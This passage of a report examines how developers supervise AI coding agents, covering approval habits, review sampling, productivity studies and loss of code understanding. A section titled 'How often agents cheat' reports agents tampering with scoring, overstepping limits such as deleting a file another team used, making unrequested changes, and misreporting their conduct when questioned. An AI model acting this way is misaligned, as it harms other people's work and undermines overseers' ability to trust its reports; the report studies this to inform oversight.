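A developer can write the plan in ordinary language and give the same text to the agent, whereas a pilot has to translate a route into settings. Planning therefore includes the first round of teaching, and the Teach stage covers only corrections. Learning also changes, because developers can write a lesson in a file that the agent will read next time instead of just remembering it. The Wait stage exists because agents can work unattended for long periods. One participant used this time to plan another task, and another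 sometimes watched YouTube.

The researchers showed participants Sheridan's framework before asking for the diagrams, which may have made the diagrams resemble it. The parts that differ from the framework, such as Wait and Review, are probably the most reliable part of the result. The sessions were also too short to show how people supervise a project over several weeks.

### One task through the loops

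Suppose the veterinary clinic's developer delegates the feature that fills cancelled appointments. In Plan, the developer asks the agent to look for gaps in the specification, revises it twice and hands it over. The developer then monitors the agent for a few minutes. In its reasoning, the agent mentions sorting the waiting list inside the new feature, which the specification forbids, so the developer sends a short correction without stopping the work. If the agent had already built the whole feature around its own ranking, the developer would have stopped it and gone back to Plan. Instead, the developer starts planning the receptionists' guide while the agent works.

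When the agent finishes, all the tests pass, including one that checks that a "yes" after the 15-minute limit doesn't secure the appointment. In Review, the developer tries this by hand as Luna's owner and gets no answer. The specification doesn't cover what to tell someone who replies late, and an owner who hears nothing may well turn up with Luna. One of Park's participants said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the agent's guesses become visible only in review.

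The developer tells the agent to send late repliers an apology (Teach), waits again and reviews the new version. The apology is too long, so the developer shortens it by hand (Manual Fix) and checks that it still goes out (Review). The developer then adds a rule to the project's files that every message inviting a reply must also handle a late one (Update Assets), so the next specification for a messaging feature can leave out that requirement.

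### What supervision demands and how developers reduce it

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from 17 May to 17 August 2026, and found three demands that recurred at several stages. Developers had to keep the agent's work in line with their intentions, because agents changed the criteria midway or added things nobody had requested. Over a long session, an agent could drift further from the task as it based each fix on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce quality standards that working code can fail to meet, for example by removing duplicated code. Finally, they had to maintain their understanding of a project they were no longer writing, so some read along while the agent worked.

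To reduce this effort, some developers put more work into planning. They had agents interview them about missing details, or asked two models for separate plans and combined the best ideas. They listed the files an agent could change and decided in advance when the work would count as finished, for example when one test passed with no changes outside one file. One developer reported that a well-planned agent could then run for days without interruption.

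Others delegated some of the supervision. They had one company's model review code written by another's, or ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Some used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. For example, a hook can run the most relevant test after each edit, to catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. Hooks run every time, so they are more reliable than written instructions, which an agent may overlook in a long session.

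The third strategy was to turn repeated corrections into something reusable, as the clinic's developer did with late replies. One person, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check for the problems they pointed out. Another had the agent record each of its mistakes in a file.

These 102 threads probably overstate how common elaborate arrangements are, because the researchers chose threads with the most passages about supervision, and 70 came from a forum for Claude Code users. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% of developers relied on another AI tool to review agents' code. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the strategies saved time or prevented errors.

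### When developers intervene and what they approve

Wu and colleagues published their study of delegation and action approval in November 2026. Over five weeks in August and September, they recruited users of coding agents through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions came from people who had finished in under 13 minutes, about half the time pilot participants took. About 64% of those who named a country lived in the United States, and half of respondents used agents every day.

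Developers gave three main reasons for working without an agent: doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%), they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill (51%), and guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task (38%). The first and last fit the idea that people delegate when it saves them time. That idea doesn't explain why about half of these developers sometimes keep a task to learn from it.

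During a task, 57% of the developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer did so because the agent was about to run a risky command (34%). Developers who had corrected misunderstandings were more likely than the others to want agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous (66% compared with 40%).

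An agent may also stop to ask permission before it runs a command, reads a file or connects to an outside service. These actions can do harm that someone reading only the finished code wouldn't see. For example, the clinic's agent might test the cancellation feature through the live messaging service and text real owners about appointments that don't exist.

The researchers asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely, and 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The overall figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve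 four of the riskier types without looking closely.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types of action more freely than other developers did. People who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, rather than compensating with closer checks.

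Not all of these approvals are mistakes, since it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it. People may also have shifted their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Still, only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble reconstructing an action they had missed.

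Supervising agents was tiring even for people who benefited from them. While 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nearly all the developers in the Ververs survey thought people should accept responsibility, but approving code without fully understanding it is a weak basis for doing so.

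The researchers also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability and 59% mentioned ways to see, limit or undo what an agent does.

### How much of the work to read

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes three ways for people to work with agents. A person in the loop inspects every change, a person on the loop improves the harness that produces the changes, and a person outside the loop says what the software should do and leaves the implementation to agents.

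Someone who reads every change can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, as Ronacher did with the missing jitter in the rate limiter. Morris adds that an experienced developer can sometimes fix in seconds a bug that an agent has repeatedly failed to fix. But agents write code faster than people can read it. Of Wu's respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Reading everything suits small changes where a single mistake could go unnoticed and do lasting harm.

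Morris prefers working on the loop. If an agent writes a confusing error message, a person in the loop corrects the message, while a person on the loop changes the instructions or checks so that later messages are clearer. Each change to the instructions or checks can then improve many future changes by the agent. OpenAI's team worked in much this way when it turned its preferences into rules for Codex. Agents can eventually suggest improvements to the harness themselves, and Morris expects people might let low-risk ones take effect automatically.

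A person on the loop still needs to know whether the harness works, and can find out by reading a random sample of changes. If a share *p* of changes contains a certain kind of fault, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reading 20 changes gives an 88% chance of finding a fault that affects one change in ten, but only an 18% chance for one that affects one in a hundred. A 95% chance of finding the rarer fault requires reading about 300 changes. Sampling therefore suits frequent, similar changes whose occasional faults the project can tolerate, but is a poor way to look for a rare but disastrous mistake.

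The argument for leaving implementation wholly to agents is that users experience what software does and never see the code. If agents can maintain untidy code, tidiness may not matter. Morris objects that agents also work faster and get stuck less often in well-organised code, so code quality still affects cost and speed.

The software company Atlassian has published an engineer's account of a project built this way. In four weeks, agents wrote Fireworks, a platform for running programs in isolated virtual machines. The engineer checks what the code does instead of reading it, for example whether a virtual machine starts within 100 milliseconds and keeps its data when it moves to another computer. Agents also write the tests, try each feature in a separate copy of the system and keep working until the tests pass. The engineer also relies on limiting how much any one change can affect, restricting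 who can make changes and releasing new versions to a small part of the system first.

This approach suits software with measurable results, where failures show quickly and people can reverse them. It is harder to defend for the security of a platform like Fireworks. A test can confirm that the system blocks the connections someone thought to try, but an overlooked opening may cause no visible failure until an attacker finds it. The account contains no defect figures, and Atlassian sells the agent it praises. The engineer still recommends following the agent's reasoning when something important is happening, and wants human reviewers to concentrate on architecture, intent and risk.

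A team can use all three approaches in one project:

| Work at the clinic | What the developer reads or tries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to medical records | Every line | Nobody can undo a leak, and it may go unnoticed |
| Script that moves the client list | Every line, then the result of a trial on a copy | Lost telephone numbers may not come to light for months |
| Routine changes to messages and forms | The automatic checks and a random sample | A recurring fault will probably show up, and one bad message does limited harm |
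| Trial versions of the booking page | Only the page itself | Mistakes are visible and take minutes to reverse |

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

The Atlassian engineer calls the agents' tests the "primary proof" that the system works. Tests like these reliably catch some mistakes, such as a change that breaks an existing feature. They are much less useful when the agent has misinterpreted what the feature should do, because its tests may contain the same error.

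For example, the clinic's rule favours whoever has waited longest. The developer means time since an owner asked for an appointment, but the agent measures time since the owner last contacted the clinic. Anyone who rings to ask about their place therefore goes to the back of the queue. The agent's tests measure waiting the same way, so they pass, and adding more tests like them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

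How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on how often faulty code would have failed. Suppose that 80% of an agent's attempts are correct and that correct code always passes. If independent tests catch 90% of the faulty attempts, an attempt that passes has a 98% chance of being correct:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98

If the agent's own tests catch only 40% of the faulty attempts because they share its mistakes, the chance that an attempt that passes is correct is 87%. If they catch none, it stays at 80%, however many tests pass. These numbers are only illustrative, but SpecGuardBench showed that agents miss many faults even when they write checks directly from a specification.

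### How often agents cheat

An agent may also understand the task but take an improper shortcut. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

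| Model, as of December 2026 | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan pays for these public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model's exact place in the ranking means little. But the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large for imprecision to explain, and rates also differ widely between models from the same company. A team that switches to a cheaper or older model may therefore need to check the model's work much more closely.

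The rates don't measure how often an agent will cheat in daily work, which may offer fewer temptations than the test. If the same rates applied, a random sample of 20 results from one agent would include a cheat almost certainly for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 57% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 15% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an agent that cheats constantly, but it will usually miss cheating by an agent that rarely does it.

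Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cybersecurity skills, it looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took such actions, and when the testers asked about them afterwards, the models said they were wrong less than half the time. AISI considers its cheating rates lower bounds because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

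Users report overeager agents far more often than agents that tamper with tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 1.2% as test tampering. That fits Wu's finding that people often step in because an agent has changed more than they requested. But users are much more likely to notice an unwanted change than a weakened test, so tampering is probably more common than the reports suggest.

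The developer can make some checks more independent with little effort. They can keep the acceptance tests where the agent can't edit them, and break a copy of the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. A model from another company can write further tests, which may avoid some of the first model's mistakes. But if the specification is ambiguous, both models may misread it in the same way. To find the mistake about waiting times, the clinic needs expected results from the people who know what the rule means. The vets' 20 reserved cases would reveal the mistake if at least one involves an owner who rang twice.

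## How much more software gets finished

Agents produce code much faster than people can, but somebody still has to review it, fit it into the project and release it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code is released. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools in 2022 or 2025 and traced their output from lines of code to finished releases.

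### From lines of code to releases

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. Each match had opened a pull request on the corresponding date and had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would mislead, because developers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period and many apparent non-users have AI tools that leave no public trace. The table shows how much more the adopters' output had grown than their matches' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

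| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer watches | Agents that work alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The study's main result is a cumulative gain of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. These totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. They combine effects on different groups of developers, so nobody has observed one person making all of these gains. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, and the researchers couldn't isolate the agents' indirect contribution.

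To check that they weren't just measuring busy periods, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs the same way on different machines, made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if busy periods caused that entire increase, most of the 109% gain from the agents that developers watched would remain.

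The estimate for releases is the weakest. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's own agent and of Codex showed almost no change. The calculation also excludes anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. That left only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. The study may understate the effect on releases because it leaves out people whose agent helped them publish their first product.

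The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With agents that developers watched, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

These results may already be out of date. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the developers' records end in March 2026.

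### Why later stages absorb the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking percentages with a model in which software passes through six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with new effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. If AI speeds up only the first stage, the later stages receive more material, but no extra effort is available to process it.

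How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace another. If review becomes 1% more expensive relative to code, a developer who wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise the ratio of code to review by σ%. If σ is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames alone produce no extra bicycles. If σ is very high, more code could replace review.

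The researchers estimated σ from autocomplete, since it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was a σ of about 0.25, with a 1% increase in material from one stage raising the output of the next by about 0.75%. If the material grows by a factor of *A* and the effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

1 ÷ ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)

Doubling the material therefore raises the next stage's output by 43%. Ten times as much material raises it by 59%, and an unlimited amount does hardly any better. Applying the formula five times gives a prediction for every later stage:

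| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 228% | (starting value) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits well, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, so the fit is only mild support for it. The formula implies that an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for the code that autocomplete added. By these estimates, faster typing had already produced nearly all of its possible gain in releases by 2022.

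Agents that developers watched raised releases by 20%, so the agents probably helped with more than writing code. The formula predicts a rise in commits of about 32%, but the measured rise was 109%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also do part of the work at later stages, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents do more of that work.

The 9.4% limit is probably too low even for a tool that only writes code. The formula holds effort at the later stages constant, but a developer who no longer types code can spend that time reviewing code. The researchers call the model highly stylized.

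Agents may also write wordier code, which would inflate the line count without producing more software. That could explain some of the drop between lines and commits, but not the drop from commits to releases. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, which suggests that developers aren't just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

### More apps, but no more use

The same study, which looked at whether people use the additional software, also tracked new releases on four sites. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before agents were common. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, then recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about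 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat at Apple and Google, and continued an earlier decline at Chrome. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings also rose from about 79% to 86% at Apple, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

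One explanation is that many of the new apps aren't worth much. When an app is easier to build, people publish weaker ideas, and they may not test and polish the result. Another is that users have limited attention. If twice as many equally good apps compete for the same number of people browsing the store, each will get fewer downloads. People also take time to discover new apps, and agents had been widely available for barely a year. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how many people keep using a new app after trying it, because poor quality would drive them away and slow discovery wouldn't.

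Total use could also stay flat while people switch to apps that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues rule this out because a growing share of new apps fails to find even a small audience, but the number that do find one can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings rises by a third.

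The marketplaces also don't include software that companies build for themselves. The veterinary clinic's booking system would never appear in an app store, but it could save the receptionists an hour a day even with only five users.

### Cursor in companies and in open-source projects

Sarkar's *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* used data from Cursor, a code editor, to study how programmers' work changed after the company released a built-in agent in November 2024. The study compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't, according to a newsletter summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* After the agent became the default way to generate code, the first group merged 39% more pull requests a week than the comparison implied they would have without the agent. Developers reversed merged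 changes no more often over the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell.

Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. An additional 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, whereas with autocomplete, less experienced people accept more. Experienced developers were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of what the agent wrote. Sarkar suggests that experienced developers may be better at describing what they want. But a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, possibly because they noticed fewer of its faults.

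*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) found a much shorter-lived gain. The study compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It could also measure quality, because automatic tools can count warnings about likely faults in the code and score its complexity.

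| Outcome | Effect of adopting Cursor | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | Three to five times as many in the first month | Gone after two months |
| Commits | 55% more in the first month, 14.5% in the second | Gone after two months |
| Warnings | 30% more on average | Throughout the six months measured |
| Complexity | 42% higher on average | Throughout the six months measured |

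Most of the extra warnings came from the projects' growth, since more code contains more faults. But complexity was about 9% higher even compared with projects of similar size and pace that didn't use Cursor, which suggests that the agent's code was harder to follow.

Complex code slows later work, but that can't explain the whole loss of speed. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain. They think many volunteers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The fading gain may therefore reflect people abandoning an early tool more than the effects of continued use.

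The two Cursor studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different settings and measure quality differently. A company can require its staff to use a tool it has paid for, while an open-source volunteer can drop it at any time. Developers reverse a change when it breaks something but rarely because it is convoluted, so code that passes Sarkar's test can still be hard to maintain.

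More recent company data are less reassuring about faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Across 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual gains lasted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. This would be expected if teams wrote more code than they could check.

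### What changed after METR's 2025 trial

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that became the best-known evidence against AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

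The trial is now mainly of historical interest because participants mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones used newer tools. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped.

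METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others of the same length. If the developer withholds those two, the trial will measure a saving of 5% instead of the true 22%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

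*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. METR believes AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It has since considered shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Nobody has a reliable randomized estimate for current agents yet.

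### Why the measurements disagree

Suppose a clinic's developer works 160 hours a month, and each feature takes eight hours of coding and eight of deciding, reviewing and releasing. The developer finishes ten features a month. An agent then cuts the coding to two hours per feature. The developer spends 40 hours producing code for 20 features, but the remaining 120 hours are enough to finish only 15. The five finished features beyond the original ten were low on the clinic's list, so each is worth half as much as the others.

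| What someone measures | Result with the agent |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 4 times |
| Amount of code | 2 times |
| Features finished | 1.5 times |
| Value of the finished features | 1.25 times |

All four numbers are correct, but they are not interchangeable, and people who report their own gains may have any of them in mind. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap because AI leads people to do jobs that were not previously worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard for some data.

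Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The gains Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 may also be too high.

Counts of code don't rely on people's memory, but they require an assumption about what the code is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if lines of code are as good and as concise as they used to be. Some colleagues at METR disagree. Kwa's condition is hard to accept because agents raised lines of code on GitHub by 741% but commits by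 only 109%.

Estimates of saved time have a similar weakness, because without AI people would have built less or chosen different work. METR (2026) examined seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long the contributions of 41 engineers to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken one person by hand. The estimate for a day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days when the engineers contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Both groups treat their figures as upper limits.

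Finished products are closer to what customers pay for, but they are rare, slow to appear and unequal in value, since a release can be a new product or just fix a typo. Counting users helps account for these differences, but user counts also depend on marketing and luck.

### Whether design is the bottleneck

Finished products and their use are the best evidence of the architect role's value, since agents can produce any amount of code from a bad design. In the O-ring model, a task that limits the whole project becomes more valuable when machines take over the other tasks. The gap between commits and releases suggests that some human work limits the project, but it isn't evidence that this work is design.

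The model by Demirer and colleagues starts with lines of code, so it has no stage for deciding what to build. The later stages mix design decisions with review, coordination and publishing. If most of the delay comes from routine review, companies may gain more from extra reviewers or better automatic checks than from better architects. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

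Use of new apps has stayed flat, which could be better evidence for the architect's value, depending on the cause. If the apps fail because nobody needs them, the scarce skill is noticing what people need, which is an architect's job. If people would like the apps but never find them, the developers need better marketing. Sarkar's result on planning comes closest to measuring the role itself, but experienced developers may both plan more and choose tasks that suit an agent. A randomized trial could separate the effects of planning and task choice by giving teams the same agents and project, assigning an experienced architect to half of them, and counting how many people still use each result a year later.

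## How people lose their understanding of the project

Finished software still has to change, and the people who change it need to know how it works. The computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge a theory. He argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' minds, and that code and documents are secondary.

### Naur's theory of the program

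Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the veterinary clinic's booking system can say which part of the clinic's work each piece of code handles, and why the code is the way it is. When the clinic wants a new feature, the programmer can see which existing part of the system it resembles and extend that part.

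Naur didn't think documents could fully hold this knowledge, mainly because of the last ability. He compared seeing that a new demand resembles an old one to recognising a face or a tune, for which nobody can write down complete criteria.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and access to group A for advice. But in several major proposals, group B ignored facilities that the documents described at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. Group A spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible,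 but their additions had made that structure useless.

Naur drew on this and one other case, both from his own experience or that of people he knew. They show that good documents are not always enough for capable, motivated programmers. They are weaker support for his claim that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. That claim depends on the idea that no set of rules can capture the relevant similarities, but language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to write the rules down. Naur's argument therefore doesn't settle whether an agent could recognise those similarities.

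In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. People notice only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. If an agent writes the code and nobody studies it, the program may never have had such a team. The clinic's developer would still know the allocation rule and the modules, but not how the code implements them.

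### From a passing test to a fault nobody can explain

Suppose an agent builds the feature that lets an emergency displace a routine appointment. A developer who wrote it by hand would probably run into a few bugs and learn from them that, for example, many couples share an animal. The agent fixes its own bugs, so the developer learns only that the tests pass. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) interviewed 33 people after a programming experiment. Five believed their own mistakes had shown them where to look for faults later.

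People also lose their understanding of a project when the changes become too large to read. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a developer said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000.

Some of those lines contain decisions. The clinic never displaces the same owner twice, so the agent has to decide how to identify an owner. It counts displacements by telephone number, because the texts go to that number. It may mention this during the session, but nobody records it in the project's files. Months later, another agent lets couples register two numbers. All the tests pass because none involves a couple, but the software can now displace the same couple twice, contrary to the design, without anyone having chosen that.

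Finally, an emergency displaces Luna's family for the second time. The developer knows that the rule forbids this but can't explain it. An agent might correct the count for families like Luna's but miss other features that also assume one number per owner.

*AI is removing the middle class of software engineering* (Herrengt, 2026) tells a similar story about a software team. A reviewer asks why some code exists, gets a link to a long conversation with Claude, and is told to read probably all of it. The team is on its fourth attempt to fix one bug, and the person who built the feature a week earlier doesn't know where its data comes from. The story is an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

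In a February blog post, Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, gave a first-hand account of a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey doesn't report how much of the code AI had written, and inexperienced students in a hurry might have had the same trouble without it, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show that AI caused it.

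### Cognitive debt and technical debt

Storey used this case to explain cognitive debt, a term already in use. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) defined it as the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how to change it. Kosmyna and colleagues had used the term in 2025 for the weaker brain connectivity they measured in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

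Ward Cunningham introduced the older idea of technical debt in 1992, as a metaphor for the extra work later that comes from releasing immature code to save time now. Technical debt is a property of the code rather than of the people who work on it, as cognitive debt is, and a project can have either without the other. The clinic's developer may know exactly why the reminder code is ugly and where to be careful with it, and an agent may write tidy code that nobody understands. If the developer asks an agent to tidy the reminder code, the technical debt falls, but the cognitive debt may rise because the developer no longer recognises the code.

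Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds a third kind, intent debt, which is the lack of a written record of a project's goals, limits and reasons. Luna's family had both cognitive debt and intent debt, since nobody knew how the software counted owners and nobody had written it down.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what they need to understand for their current or future work. By that definition, a script that the clinic will run once and delete creates almost no debt. The definition is hard to apply because people have to guess what they will need.

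Storey suggests treating it as a warning sign when someone changes the code and gets a different result from the one they expected. A team could track this with little effort by writing down a prediction before each important change.

### Experiments on how well people understand the code

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java code by hand, wrote another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece the person had written and five in a ready-made version of the third. They asked the person to find these faults. Participants didn't know about this test while they were programming.

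| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the search. At that rate, a person would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But people missed 20% of the faults in code they had written with the chatbot, compared with 11.5% in code written by hand, and a missed fault can waste far more than 30 seconds. The tasks were also tiny, and people were tested soon after finishing them. The gap could be much wider for a whole project that an agent wrote over several months.

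In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, except for any extract in the question.

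| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

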